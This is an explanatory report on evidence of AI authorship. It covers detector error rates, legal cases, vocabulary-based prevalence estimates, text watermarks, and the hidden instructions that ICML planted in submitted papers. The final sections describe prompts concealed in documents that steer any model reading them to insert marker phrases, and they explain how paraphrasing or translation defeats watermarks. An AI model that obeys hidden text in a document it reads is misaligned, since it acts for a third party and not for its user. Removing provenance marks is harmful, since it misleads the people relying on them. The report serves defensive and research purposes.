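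Zeng and Nini tested whether GPT-4o, a 2024 model, could do better. They used emails from the energy company Enron by 76 authors, text and chat messages by 46, and tweets by 60. For each collection, they gave the model samples of each target author's writing and asked it to rewrite one other person's text in that author's style. They tried four kinds of instruction, from a single sentence to a procedure in which the model drafted several versions and voted on the best.

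The researchers then compared the imitations with the targets' real writing using six authorship verification methods, which estimate whether two sets of texts have the same author. The likelihood ratios mostly favored an author other than the target, whichever instruction the researchers had used. Imitated tweets were the easiest to reject, and imitated emails the hardest. One neural method, AdHominem, often gave ratios close to 1, which are inconclusive. Two other methods rejected slightly fewer imitations than real texts by people other than the target.

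Other methods did better on imitations than on real people's writing. On the Enron emails, a neural method called LUAR had a 69% higher rate of correct rejections for imitations than for genuine emails by other people. For a method that looks for shared sequences of characters, the rate was 40% higher. Because a rate can't exceed 100%, LUAR can't have rejected more than 59% of the genuine emails, so it favoured the wrong person as the author at least 41% of the time. The character-sequence method must have done so at least 28% of the time. Both error rates are far above PCAST's 5%, and emails often appear in criminal cases.

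The researchers attribute part of the result to vocabulary, because GPT-4o's imitations used more varied words than the real authors, who repeated their favourite phrases. Zeng and Nini suggest that the neural methods may have been partly detecting machine-generated text rather than a mismatch with a particular author's style. If so, they might also reject a real email because its author had asked a chatbot to polish it. In a murder investigation, that mistake could make a victim's genuine message look like a forgery.

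The experiment is good evidence that simple imitation with GPT-4o fails. It doesn't rule out successful imitation by a model trained on a large collection of the target's writing, which Zeng and Nini deliberately left aside, or by newer models. Mikros cites a study of Japanese writing in which a newer model's output was closer to human style than GPT-4o's. Each collection in the experiment also had only one source text, and another might have been easier or harder to disguise.

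### A student's case against Adelphi University

Disputes over AI detectors usually begin in universities, where the standard of proof is lower than in a criminal trial. In November 2024 Orion Newby, a first-year student at Adelphi University in New York, submitted an essay for a world civilisation course. He is autistic and had received help from a tutor in a university support programme. His professor, Micah Oelze, gave the essay a zero and reported him for using AI, citing a score of 100% from the detector in Turnitin, a program universities use to check student work.

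Newby denied it. His parents ran the essay through two other detectors, Grammarly's and ZeroGPT, which gave it a 0% chance of being AI-written. The university found him responsible, ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop and rejected his appeal. He sued in July 2025. According to Newsday, he argued that his disabilities and tutoring had influenced the style of the essay, which the university considered too advanced for a first-year student.

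Newby won in January 2026, when the judge annulled the finding and ordered the university to remove it from his record (Marber, 2026, *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*). A New York court reviewing a private university's discipline considers only whether the university acted arbitrarily or failed to substantially follow its own rules. The judge therefore did not decide whether Newby had used AI or whether Turnitin's detector was accurate.

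The most damaging evidence against the university was an email Oelze sent Newby after the finding. He said he had expected the integrity office to make its own decision, and suggested replying that the essay was not written with AI. He didn't plainly withdraw his accusation, but Marber held that the email at least undermined it. She also found that the university had not let Newby consult an adviser of his choice and had ignored the results from the other two detectors. The official who issued the finding had also handled the appeal.

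*AI and Plagiarism in Higher Education*, by the law firm Steptoe, cites the case as a success for a student whose university had used detection tools. The ruling did not settle whether the 100% score was reliable, so a university with fairer procedures could rely on the same score and still win.

The detector results alone couldn't have settled the case. One detector returned a score of 100% and two returned 0%, and the ruling gives no error rate for any of them. Counting how many detectors agree isn't enough without knowing how often each one misclassifies writing by students like Newby, including those who work with a tutor. The dispute was also partly about what counts as AI use. Oelze reported that Newby admitted using Grammarly, which can both correct grammar and generate text. A likelihood ratio would have to compare the university's accusation with the possibility that Newby used Grammarly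 to correct grammar, as well as the possibility that the essay was written without any software.

### The order against Workado

In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission accused the company Workado of misleading customers by advertising its AI detector as 98% accurate. The agency alleged that Workado lacked evidence for the figure and that testing had found the detector just 53% accurate on general-purpose content. The case concerned advertising, so the agency didn't have to decide who wrote any particular text.

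Applying an error rate from one kind of text to another can mislead. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025), Workado's customers submitted marketing material, but the model behind its detector had been adjusted to classify only academic writing accurately. Even with a sound result for academic papers, the company could therefore have misled its customers.

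The comparison with a coin toss is less certain, because neither the press release nor the FTC's analysis gives the detector's false-positive rate. The analysis describes the 53% as the detector's accuracy on AI-generated text, which is its recall. A detector with that recall would be almost useless if it wrongly flagged half of human texts, but if it flagged only 1% of them, its flags would have a likelihood ratio of 53 and be fairly strong evidence.

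Workado settled the case without formally acknowledging wrongdoing, according to CyberScoop. The final order, which Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues* dates to 28 August 2025, requires the company to have reliable evidence for any claim about a detector's effectiveness but sets no minimum accuracy. Workado could lawfully sell a detector with 60% accuracy if it could prove the figure and didn't mislead people about what it meant.

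### Proposed Rule 707

Federal courts already require an expert who testifies about a detector's result to use reliable methods. It is less clear what they require when a party offers the result without an expert, for example through a teacher who pasted an essay into a website and printed the score. A committee of judges and lawyers drafted Federal Rule of Evidence 707 to cover such cases. Under the draft, AI output that would count as expert testimony if it came from a human would have to meet the same reliability requirements.

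The rule is not in force. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish a draft. The Department of Justice dissented, arguing that existing rules already covered machine-generated evidence. Other critics feared that the draft would make it harder to use routine evidence such as location data, or that poorer litigants would be unable to afford the necessary experts.

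In May 2026 the committee revised the draft but decided not to advance it (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). The new version would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system works. In exceptional circumstances a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests showing "a low rate of error", though the draft, like *Daubert*, gives no numerical threshold.

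The committee's proposed note to the rule lists questions for a judge to consider, including whether the system's training data represent the people in the case, whether anyone has validated it in similar circumstances, and whether people independent of its developer have evaluated it. A commercial detector might do well on independent evaluation, since outside researchers have tested several. A university that had never tested the detector on its own students' writing would have trouble showing validation in similar circumstances. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the result, unless an expert can show how the system was trained and that its error rate is low. Most commercial detectors could have this problem because they are trained classifiers.

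The committee considering proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule is needed at all, according to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* estimated in May 2026 that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The rule would not bind university panels even if it were adopted.

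Leftover chatbot text and writing style could have a different use under a separate draft, Rule 901(c), which covers fabricated evidence created by generative AI, including text. A party claiming that the other side used a chatbot to fabricate an email would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The side offering the email would then have to show that it was more likely than not authentic. A chatbot's remark left in the email might well meet the first requirement, whereas a detector's score would probably lead to an argument about its error rate. Furman reports that the committee is keeping the rule in reserve, partly because only 15 judges in a survey said they had dealt with deepfake issues.

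## Estimates of how much text is machine-written

A court or disciplinary panel has to decide who wrote a particular text, but a publisher drafting an AI policy usually needs to know what share of a whole collection is machine-written. Writing style can help to estimate that share even when it is too weak as evidence to judge a single document. The newest estimates are that 89% of biomedical papers showed signs of AI help by December 2025, and that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text by August 2026. Both figures depend on how often human writing resembles a model's, which is becoming harder to measure.

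### Why a weak signal can measure a population

Suppose that 10% of human abstracts and 20% of machine-written ones contain a certain word. Finding the word in one abstract only doubles the odds that the abstract was machine-written. But if a fifth of a collection of 100,000 abstracts were machine-written, the share containing the word would rise from 10% to 12%. Chance would typically move that share by only about 0.1 percentage points, so it could not plausibly explain the rise, even though nobody could tell from the word alone which abstracts were machine-written.

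These estimates work because random differences between writers average out in a large collection. Adding more text does not remove the error caused by a new fashion in human writing.

### Excess vocabulary

*Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) searched 15.1 million PubMed abstracts from 2010 to 2024 for words that appeared more often than expected from earlier years. Researchers estimated the death toll of the COVID-19 pandemic in a similar way, by comparing the number of deaths with the number expected from earlier years.

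Researchers calculated the share of each year's abstracts that contained each word. They then extended the trend from 2021 and 2022 to predict each word's share in 2024 if chatbots had never appeared. The share of abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than predicted. If models caused the whole surplus, they must have processed at least 5.2% of abstracts.

Words also become more common when research topics change, so the researchers sorted the surplus words by hand into content words and style words. During the pandemic, nearly all were content words, such as "remdesivir". In 2024, nearly all were style words, 379 in total, and two thirds of those were verbs.

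The researchers then counted abstracts containing at least one of 291 rarer words, which gave a surplus of 13.6 percentage points. The same count with a separate set of ten common words, including "crucial" and "insights", gave 13.4. They averaged the two and concluded that models had processed at least 13.5% of 2024 abstracts.

This is a minimum because a model can edit an abstract without adding any of the words, and because some edited abstracts would have contained one anyway. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, allow for the second problem with a tighter formula:

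minimum share = (observed share − expected share) / (1 − expected share)

In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained "these", compared with an expected 33%. Only the 67% of abstracts expected to lack the word could add to this 17-point surplus, so the minimum machine-written share is 17/67, or about 25%.

The formula gives the true share only if every AI-assisted text contains the word. That is unrealistic for one word, but a long text is more likely to contain at least one word from a large set. Holzwarth and colleagues therefore tried sets of different sizes, discarded those with large statistical errors, and used the highest remaining minimum as their estimate of the true share. They applied this method to 1.19 million open-access biomedical papers from 2017 to 2025.

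| Text examined | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 31% | 53% | 68% |
| Full paper | 52% | 77% | 89% |

The estimate for 2024 abstracts is more than twice the earlier minimum of 13.5%. The figures for full papers are higher because they count every paper in which a model helped with any section, so 89% is not the share of text that a model wrote. For random 255-word passages from December 2025, the estimate was 68% in discussion sections and 32% in methods sections.

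In a simulation, the method came within two percentage points of the true share, but the researchers had given it accurate human word frequencies. For real papers, they have to extrapolate those frequencies from the years 2018 to 2022, and the result is sensitive to this extrapolation. In one version of the analysis, about 95% of 2025 papers contained at least one of 251 listed words, which led to an estimate of 68%. That estimate implies that about 84% of papers would have contained a listed word without AI. If changes in people's own writing habits had raised that share to 90%, the estimate would fall to 50%. Because a typical paper has about 5,000 words, an author who picks up even one listed word could affect the count.

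Holzwarth and colleagues believe that such changes in human writing are smaller and slower than the effect of direct editing by models. They also cite a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, in which more than 70% of respondents used models for writing assistance. The survey makes a high figure plausible but can't confirm 89%.

### The mixture estimate

Another method treats a collection of texts as a mixture of human-written and machine-written sentences and estimates the proportion of each. Liang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, applied it to 1.1 million papers from January 2020 to September 2024.

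They began with human-written papers from before ChatGPT. A model summarised paragraphs from such papers as outlines, then wrote new paragraphs from the outlines, which produced machine text with similar content. The researchers counted how often each word appeared in human and machine sentences. Finally, they looked for the machine share, α, that made the sentences in each month's papers most probable, using this formula for each sentence:

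probability of the sentence = (1 − α) × its probability if human + α × its probability if machine

As a simplified example, if one word appears in 1% of human sentences, 5% of machine sentences and 1.8% of the sentences in a new collection, then α, the estimated share of machine-written sentences in that collection, is (1.8 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 20%. The real method combines evidence from the whole vocabulary.

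In tests on mixtures containing up to 25% machine text, the method's estimates were within 3.5 percentage points of the true share. Its estimate for computer science abstracts rose from 2.4% in November 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, to 22.5% in September 2024. For mathematics abstracts, the September 2024 estimate was 7.7%.

These estimates are shares of sentences, so they can't be compared directly with shares of abstracts or papers. They also mostly exclude light AI editing, because having a model proofread the text raised the estimate by only about one point.

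The machine text a study uses for comparison can change its estimate considerably. Holzwarth and colleagues note that two mixture studies of computer science abstracts from early 2024 produced estimates of 18% and 35%. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) points out that the higher estimate, from Geng and Trotta, depends on one model's response to a single revision prompt. Authors use many models and prompts, and nobody has a representative sample of the resulting text.

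Many of the same researchers also studied text outside science. In *The widespread adoption of large language model-assisted writing across society*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimated that models had assisted with about 24% of corporate press releases, 18% of consumer financial complaints and 14% of United Nations press releases by late 2024. They reported that growth had levelled off by then. Growth on the web has since accelerated.

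### Correcting a detector's flag rate

Researchers can also run a detector on a sample of texts. The share it flags (the flag rate) includes some human texts and leaves out the machine texts it misses:

flag rate = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate

Solving for prevalence gives the correction:

prevalence = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

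Suppose a detector with 85% recall flags 15% of a collection. If its false-positive rate is 1%, the share of machine-written text is (15 − 1)/(85 − 1), or 16.7%. If the rate is 5%, the share is (15 − 5)/(85 − 5), or 12.5%. The uncorrected 15% is too low in the first case and too high in the second. At a false-positive rate of 15%, the same result would be consistent with no machine-written text.

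Counting flagged documents can underestimate how much text AI has influenced. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) estimates from word frequencies that language models influenced 26.9% of engineering abstracts in 2025, but its test of individual abstracts flagged only 18.8%. The test flagged under 1% of abstracts from before 2023. If the population estimate is right, the test caught about two thirds of the AI-influenced abstracts.

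### A quarter of web pages

The largest recent study of web text shows why researchers need to measure a detector's false-positive rate on the kind of text they study. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from January 2019 to August 2026 in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They ran two detectors, using a free version of Pangram on every page and Binoculars on pages with English text.

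The researchers set the threshold of Pangram's free version to flag 1% of human texts in a benchmark. On web pages from before 2022, it flagged 4.5% of English pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. To check whether these flags were mistakes, the researchers ran Pangram's commercial version on 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged two, neither of which was among the 1,593 that the free version had flagged. The free version's mistakes clustered on particular sites, so page templates may have triggered them.

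The free detector had a recall of about 72.5% on fully AI-generated English text. It flagged 28.5% of bilingual pages from years when hardly anyone was publishing machine-written text. Correcting that figure using this recall and the benchmark's 1% false-positive rate would have produced an estimated prevalence of 38%, which is far too high.

Visokay and colleagues instead used the old pages to estimate separate false-positive rates by language, text length, type of web address and how well connected the site was. Using a model, they estimated that about 24% of pages had AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, with a 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. The estimated share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. It was 29.5% on .com sites and about 6% on .edu and .gov sites.

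The narrow interval doesn't reflect all the uncertainty in the assumptions. The 17% estimate for pages without English assumes the detector catches only 36% of machine-written text, a rate measured on output from 2023-era models. The test texts included Chinese and German but not French, Spanish or Japanese. If the detector catches less text from newer models, the true share is higher.

### British and Swedish parliamentary texts

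Parliaments keep dated records that go back long before ChatGPT, which makes false positives easier to check. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues, 2026) builds a detector for each country from 1,400 older human texts and machine versions written from summaries of them. The detectors add up positive and negative weights for words and pairs of words, so a reader can see what led to each flag.

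The researchers applied them to 4,209 written statements to the UK Parliament and 13,565 motions in the Swedish parliament. They first scored each text as a whole, then flagged any text with at least one paragraph that looked machine-written. The last row of the table covers texts up to April 2026.

| UK year | Whole text | Any paragraph | Swedish session | Whole text | Any paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
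| 2021 | 0.13% | 2.35% | | | |
| 2022 | 0.13% | 3.51% | 2021–22 | 0.03% | 0.99% |
| 2023 | 0.13% | 4.44% | 2022–23 | 0.11% | 1.66% |
| 2024 | 0.29% | 6.09% | 2023–24 | 1.85% | 4.06% |
| 2025 | 0.23% | 8.09% | 2024–25 | 4.73% | 7.99% |
| 2026 | 2.12% | 15.45% | 2025–26 | 6.47% | 9.43% |

The earliest period for each country predates ChatGPT, so the researchers used it to measure false positives. Scoring whole texts produced one false positive in each country. The paragraph test produced more, but its 2026 flag rates were about 13 percentage points above the earliest UK rate and 8 above the earliest Swedish rate. This is good evidence that models wrote or heavily edited parts of some recent texts.

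The size of the increase is less certain. The UK paragraph rate rose from 2.35% to 3.51% in 2022, although ChatGPT came out only at the end of November that year. Chance could explain a difference that small, but the difference shows that one year's texts don't give a precise false-positive rate.

These are also flag rates, which the researchers did not correct for machine-written texts the detectors missed. They trained the detectors on output from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and, for the UK, also GPT-5 mini. The detectors may therefore recognise recent chatbot text better than chatbot text from 2023, in which case some of the increase comes from better detection.

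### The gap between use and disclosure

Suvanto and colleagues searched the parliamentary texts for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "Copilot" and found no disclosure of AI use. They call this an egregious violation of transparency guidelines, though they acknowledge that the guidelines are not binding. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* reports that the detector Pangram flagged 9.1% of 186,507 articles from summer 2025 as wholly or partly AI-generated. The researchers, some of whom work for Pangram's maker, read 200 flagged articles and found that only seven disclosed any use of AI.

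*Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) found that only 76 of about 75,000 scientific papers (0.1%) declared AI writing tools. He and Bu counted disclosures in full texts, but used the mixture method on the abstracts of 5.2 million papers to estimate AI use. The disclosure rate rose from 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% two years later, when the estimated share of AI content was still about 40 times the disclosure rate.

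That ratio does not measure rule-breaking, because He and Bu could not distinguish permitted polishing from the generation of whole passages. They counted disclosures in the methods and acknowledgements sections, but some journals collect them through a cover letter or submission form instead. The ratio also compares a share of text with a share of papers. Still, these problems are unlikely to explain the whole gap. When Liang and colleagues read 200 computer science papers from February 2024, only two disclosed using a model to help with the writing.

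The table compares the ways of measuring AI use in the scientific literature.

| Evidence | Texts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Declared use (He and Bu) | Full papers since 2023 | 76 of 75,172, or about 0.1% |
| Leftover chatbot text (Glynn) | Academic documents found by searching for phrases | 768 suspected cases by November 2025 |
| Excess vocabulary (Kobak and colleagues) | Biomedical abstracts, 2024 | At least 13.5% |
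| Mixture estimate (Liang and colleagues) | Computer science abstracts, September 2024 | 22.5% of sentences |
| Revised excess vocabulary (Holzwarth and colleagues) | Full biomedical papers, December 2025 | 89% |

The rows cover different fields, dates and degrees of AI use, so subtracting one from another would mean little, but the differences in scale are still informative. Kobak and colleagues calculate that 13.5% amounts to at least 200,000 biomedical papers a year. Even if all of Glynn's cases were biomedical papers from 2024, they would be fewer than one in 260 of those papers. Searches for leftover chatbot text therefore find only a tiny part of the AI use that writing style suggests.

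He and Bu also found that AI use grew at similar rates in journals with and without AI policies. About 70% of the journals had a policy in January 2025. Nobody had recorded when each policy began, so some policies may have been too recent to affect the papers.

### How the measures drift

Estimates based on words go out of date as people and models change how they write. According to *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2026), use of "delve" had risen by about 1,500% by 2024 and "intricate" by about 700%. Thelwall (2026), in *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, tracked 80 LLM-associated terms in 1.25 million MDPI articles. Some became less common between 2024 and 2025, while others kept rising. Models also seem to avoid "moreover", although Wikipedia's deletion policy lists its overuse as a feature of AI writing.

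Authors may delete words that they know readers associate with ChatGPT, and newer models may use those words less. Both changes make estimates too low. People who adopt words that models overuse in their own writing make estimates too high.

Suppose that 30% of abstracts are machine-written, and that a set of words appears in 40% of those and 10% of human ones. The words then appear in 19% of all abstracts, and a researcher who knows both rates can correctly estimate the machine-written share at 30%. If new models use the words in only 25% of abstracts, a researcher who still assumes 40% will estimate 15%. If the models don't change but human use rises to 15%, a researcher who still assumes 10% will estimate 42%. If both changes happen and the researcher misses both, the errors happen to mostly cancel, and the estimate will be 27%.

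Errors in these estimates can also differ between groups. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate AI use in 2025 at 37% for papers from mostly English-speaking countries and 72% for papers from other countries. Kobak and colleagues suggest that native English speakers may use models just as often but be better at noticing and removing unnatural words. If so, part of the gap reflects differences in editing rather than in AI use.

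### Recalibration

Monitors can correct for some of this by regularly remeasuring both human and machine text. Old documents from the same source are a good starting point for estimating the false-positive rate, but monitors also need new samples written under supervision.

They also need fresh output from current models, prompted both to edit text lightly and to write full drafts. The texts used to measure recall should not come from the detector's training data, so Visokay and colleagues left out a benchmark that did. Including it would have raised the free Pangram detector's apparent recall on fully AI-generated English text from 72.5% to 90% and lowered the estimated prevalence by about a fifth. Lists of marker words also need updating, because a list from 2024 leaves out words that only later models overuse.

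Running a new detector on the old samples as well keeps a change in software from looking like a change in writing. A second method helps most if it makes different mistakes. Of 1.77 million older web pages, the free Pangram detector and Binoculars both flagged the same 5,278, close to the 5,422 expected if their false positives were unrelated. By contrast, He and Bu's mixture estimates rose and fell almost exactly in step with their excess-vocabulary estimates, but both methods count words, so the same drift in word use could skew both.

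### Why a population estimate cannot support an accusation

Even an accurate estimate of how much text is machine-written does not show which texts are. The word "these" helped to show that models had edited many biomedical abstracts, but it is weak evidence about any one of them because half of all abstracts contained it. If 68% of abstracts in December 2025 were AI-assisted, as Holzwarth and colleagues estimate, finding "these" in one would raise the probability that it was AI-assisted to only about 79%.

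Using a group's rate of AI use as evidence against its members would also be unfair. Holzwarth and colleagues' estimates for 2025 are 85% for papers from South Korea and 28% for those from the UK. An editor who relied on these figures would be more suspicious of the same paper if its first author worked in Seoul, and the author could not rebut a national average. The estimates also include language polishing, which many journals allow.

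The newspaper researchers say they do not definitively attribute any article to AI. Others draw conclusions about individuals more readily. In October 2026, days after announcing its winner, the Caine Prize for African Writing put the winning story under review because a journalist had reported that a commercial detector flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI, and Visokay and colleagues, who describe the case, knew of no conclusive finding. To settle it, the judges would need evidence about how the author wrote this story, which an estimate of how many short stories are machine-written would not provide.

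## Marks and records made on purpose

Leftover chatbot text produces few false accusations, but it catches only careless authors. Planted marks are meant to give equally reliable evidence about careful authors. An AI company or a conference organiser puts a signal into a text or document so that someone can recognise AI use later. Provenance records, such as signed metadata and drafting histories, instead document how somebody produced a text. These methods became much more common in 2026, when EU law began to require AI companies to mark what their models write.

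### A watermark worked by hand

A watermark is a pattern deliberately placed in a model's word choices that someone with the key can detect. Watermarking is possible because a model usually has more than one acceptable next word. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every token and draws one at random using those probabilities, and the watermark influences the draw.

Räz describes a scheme that Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023. Before the model generates each token, a secret function uses the previous token to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The division looks random, but the same token always produces the same lists. The software then makes every green token somewhat more probable. Anyone who has the secret function can later recreate the lists for each token in a text and count the green tokens.

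A simpler version banned red tokens. "Obama" would then have a 50% chance of being red after "Barack", in which case the model could never write the full name. Raising the probability of green tokens avoids this problem, because a modest increase hardly affects a nearly certain choice.

The z-score measures how far the green count exceeds what chance would produce:

z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

T is the number of tokens checked, G is the number of green ones, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list, here one half. Suppose a 16-token sentence has 12 green tokens. An unmarked sentence of that length would have 8 on average, with a standard deviation of 2, so z is 2. About one unmarked sentence in 26 would score at least that high. A 64-token paragraph with the same proportion of green tokens would have 48, against an expected 32 with a standard deviation of 4. Its z is 4, and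 only about one unmarked paragraph in 26,000 would score at least that high.

A checker can calculate these false-positive rates from the random division of the vocabulary, without a sample of human writing. A lawyer's formal prose is no more likely to contain green tokens than anyone else's. But the calculation assumes that each token is independent evidence, so a checker has to allow for repeated phrases, which have the same colours every time.

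Kirchenbauer and colleagues also calculated that, with a threshold of z = 4, the test would miss fewer than 1.4% of unedited marked texts that are 200 tokens long and have enough variety in the possible word choices.

### How SynthID-Text differs

The green-list scheme changes the model's probabilities, and its designers found that this could reduce quality where the next word was only moderately predictable. SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, can leave the probabilities unchanged on average and alter only the source of the randomness. Claude uses a version of it. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and", where either "overcast" or "grey" would do. The watermark chooses between them using the key and the preceding few words instead of the usual random number.

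Google's method does this with a knockout tournament. In the simplest case, the model draws two candidate words using its ordinary probabilities. The key gives each word a score of 0 or 1, and the word with the higher score wins, with ties settled at random. If "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely, the two candidates will be different words half the time. The winner then scores 1 three times in four, because it scores 0 only if both words do. When both candidates are the same word, the winner scores 1 half the time. The average score is therefore 0.625, compared with 0.5 for text written without the key. Across many sentences, "overcast" still appears as often as it would without the key. The full method uses more rounds, which strengthens the signal.

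By the same arithmetic, some text can't carry a watermark. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", both candidates will be "Mathematica", so the average stays at 0.5. Quotations, factual passages and most computer code also leave the model few choices.

Critics say any influence on word choice must make writing worse. The law firm ArentFox Schiff, in *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, warns that a model will sometimes choose a less precise word because the watermark favours it. This objection applies more to the green-list scheme than to SynthID-Text. According to Anthropic, Google tested its watermark on some of the traffic to its Gemini chatbot and found no significant difference in users' ratings. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code on marking AI content, says quality suffers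 only in very short texts.

### Editing, translation and unmarked models

Editing weakens a watermark gradually. If someone rewrites the 64-token paragraph so that half of its tokens are green only by chance, the expected green count falls from 48 to 40 and z falls from 4 to 2. A 256-token text edited the same way would still have a z of 4. Replacing one word also changes the lists for the next, so small edits can weaken the watermark more than they seem to.

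Anthropic warns in *How Claude marks AI-generated content* that heavy editing, paraphrasing or translation can leave no detectable mark, but it doesn't say how often this happens. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* that OpenAI found in its own tests that editing can weaken its watermark. Without comparable figures, nobody outside the companies can say whether these watermarks survive paraphrasing and translation better than the stylistic signals that commercial detectors use.

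Räz reports a 2023 proof by Zhang and colleagues that no watermark can withstand every efficient attempt to remove it without lowering the text's quality. The proof assumes that the attacker can judge a text's quality and make changes that usually preserve it. The final text may differ in meaning from the original, as long as it answers the same prompt equally well. The proof therefore doesn't show how often an ordinary paraphrase removes a mark, although the researchers used their approach to defeat the green-list scheme.

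Translation can also add a watermark. When Claude translates a historian's Spanish article into English, it chooses every English word, so the translation carries the mark even though the historian wrote the original. Proofreading usually doesn't leave a detectable mark, because it changes too little, such as a few commas. Watermarking therefore has an advantage over detectors that flag light AI editing, but it still can't be used to tell whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it.

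A missing watermark is weak evidence of human authorship, because a key can detect only text from models that use it. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without a watermark, since they control the software that selects its tokens. Large companies also differ in coverage. Anthropic marks text worldwide because it has no durable way to limit the watermark to one region. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* that OpenAI's system, textGrain, applies to eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU, and that business customers elsewhere who connect to its models through their own software can opt in.

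### Who holds the key

If a company keeps its key secret, nobody else can check its claim that its model wrote a text. Räz imagines a company falsely certifying that its model wrote part of an old dissertation by an official who wants strict AI regulation. Räz admits that this example is contrived. The official could refute the claim by showing that the text existed before the model did, but not everyone has a dated copy. A company could also sell unmarked output to customers willing to pay for secrecy.

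Publishing the watermark's key would let anyone verify a result, but it would also help people remove or forge the watermark. Räz prefers a compromise in which an independent body holds the keys and runs the checks. This would prevent companies from issuing false certificates, though not from selling unmarked text.

For now, the companies control access. Anthropic offers its watermark detector privately to groups such as regulators, journalists, researchers and educational organisations, and OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes a phased approach that starts with researchers. A university might therefore be able to check an essay when the accused student can't. Before relying on the result, a disciplinary panel should at least ask for the score, the threshold and the false-positive rate, because a yes-or-no answer omits them.

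### Hidden instructions for reviewers

A conference can plant a mark without an AI company's help, because reviewers who want a chatbot to write their review usually upload the paper. *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) tested a method in which the organiser picks a phrase at random from a long list for each paper, then hides an instruction in the file for any model to include that phrase in its review. A human reviewer doesn't see the instruction and could use the phrase only by coincidence.

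The organiser can calculate the risk of coincidence in advance because it depends on the random choice, not on how people write. If a human-written review happens to contain one phrase from a list of 100,000, there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that it is the phrase chosen for that paper. For a whole conference of human-written reviews, the limit is:

chance of any false flag ≤ total appearances of listed phrases / number of phrases on the list

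Rao and colleagues checked this on 10,022 reviews from 2021, before ChatGPT. One list contained 109,989 made-up citations, each a surname and a year. Reviews contained an average of 0.032 of them, or about 320 in total, so a citation picked at random from the list had at most a 0.3% chance of falsely flagging even one review. The average review contained 4.6 terms from a second list of 1,000 rare technical terms, so a term picked at random from that list would lead to about 46 false flags. The method therefore needs a long list of phrases that reviewers rarely use.

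The 2024 models tested included the made-up citation in 98.6% of reviews when the instruction was hidden with the best method. Some other combinations of phrase and hiding method hardly ever worked. When another model paraphrased the reviews, 94% to 100% of the citations remained, depending on the model, but prescribed opening words never did. The researchers also mixed 100 marked reviews into the 2021 collection and limited the chance of any false flag to 0.1%. They caught 92 of the marked reviews and flagged no human ones.

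### What happened at ICML 2026

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) used this approach in 2026. Its organisers report the results in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026). Reviewers worked under either a complete ban on language models or a policy that allowed them for understanding papers and polishing reviews. The organisers did not assign the ban to anyone who strongly preferred the permissive policy.

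Each paper submitted to ICML contained hidden instructions telling a model to include two phrases in its review, drawn from a dictionary of 170,000. The organisers flagged 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use a model. A person checked every case, partly to exclude reviewers who had only mentioned the hidden text. ICML deleted the flagged reviews and rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because their designated reviewers had broken the rule. It also removed 51 people from the reviewer pool because more than half of their reviews had been flagged.

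The organisers put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review at one in 10,000. That is far stronger than a detector's false-positive rate of one in 10,000, which applies to each text separately and would produce several false flags among tens of thousands of reviews. But the organisers' figure covers only coincidental matches and assumes that no honest reviewer came across the instruction. Someone using screen-reading software might hear text that other people can't see.

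The complete ban made the evidence easier to interpret. The organisers didn't have to establish whether a model had written a review or only polished it, because these reviewers had agreed not to use one for either purpose. Under the permissive policy, the same phrase would not have shown which had happened.

The 795 cases are probably only part of the rule-breaking. The method was public knowledge for almost all of the review period, and the organisers say it was not difficult to get around. Even when a reviewer uploaded the paper, models sometimes failed to follow the instruction, although most followed it more than 80% of the time in tests. The method therefore still catches mainly careless people, but it can catch some who would not leave chatbot text in a review, because a reviewer who proofreads will delete a chatbot's apology but may see nothing odd about an ordinary phrase.

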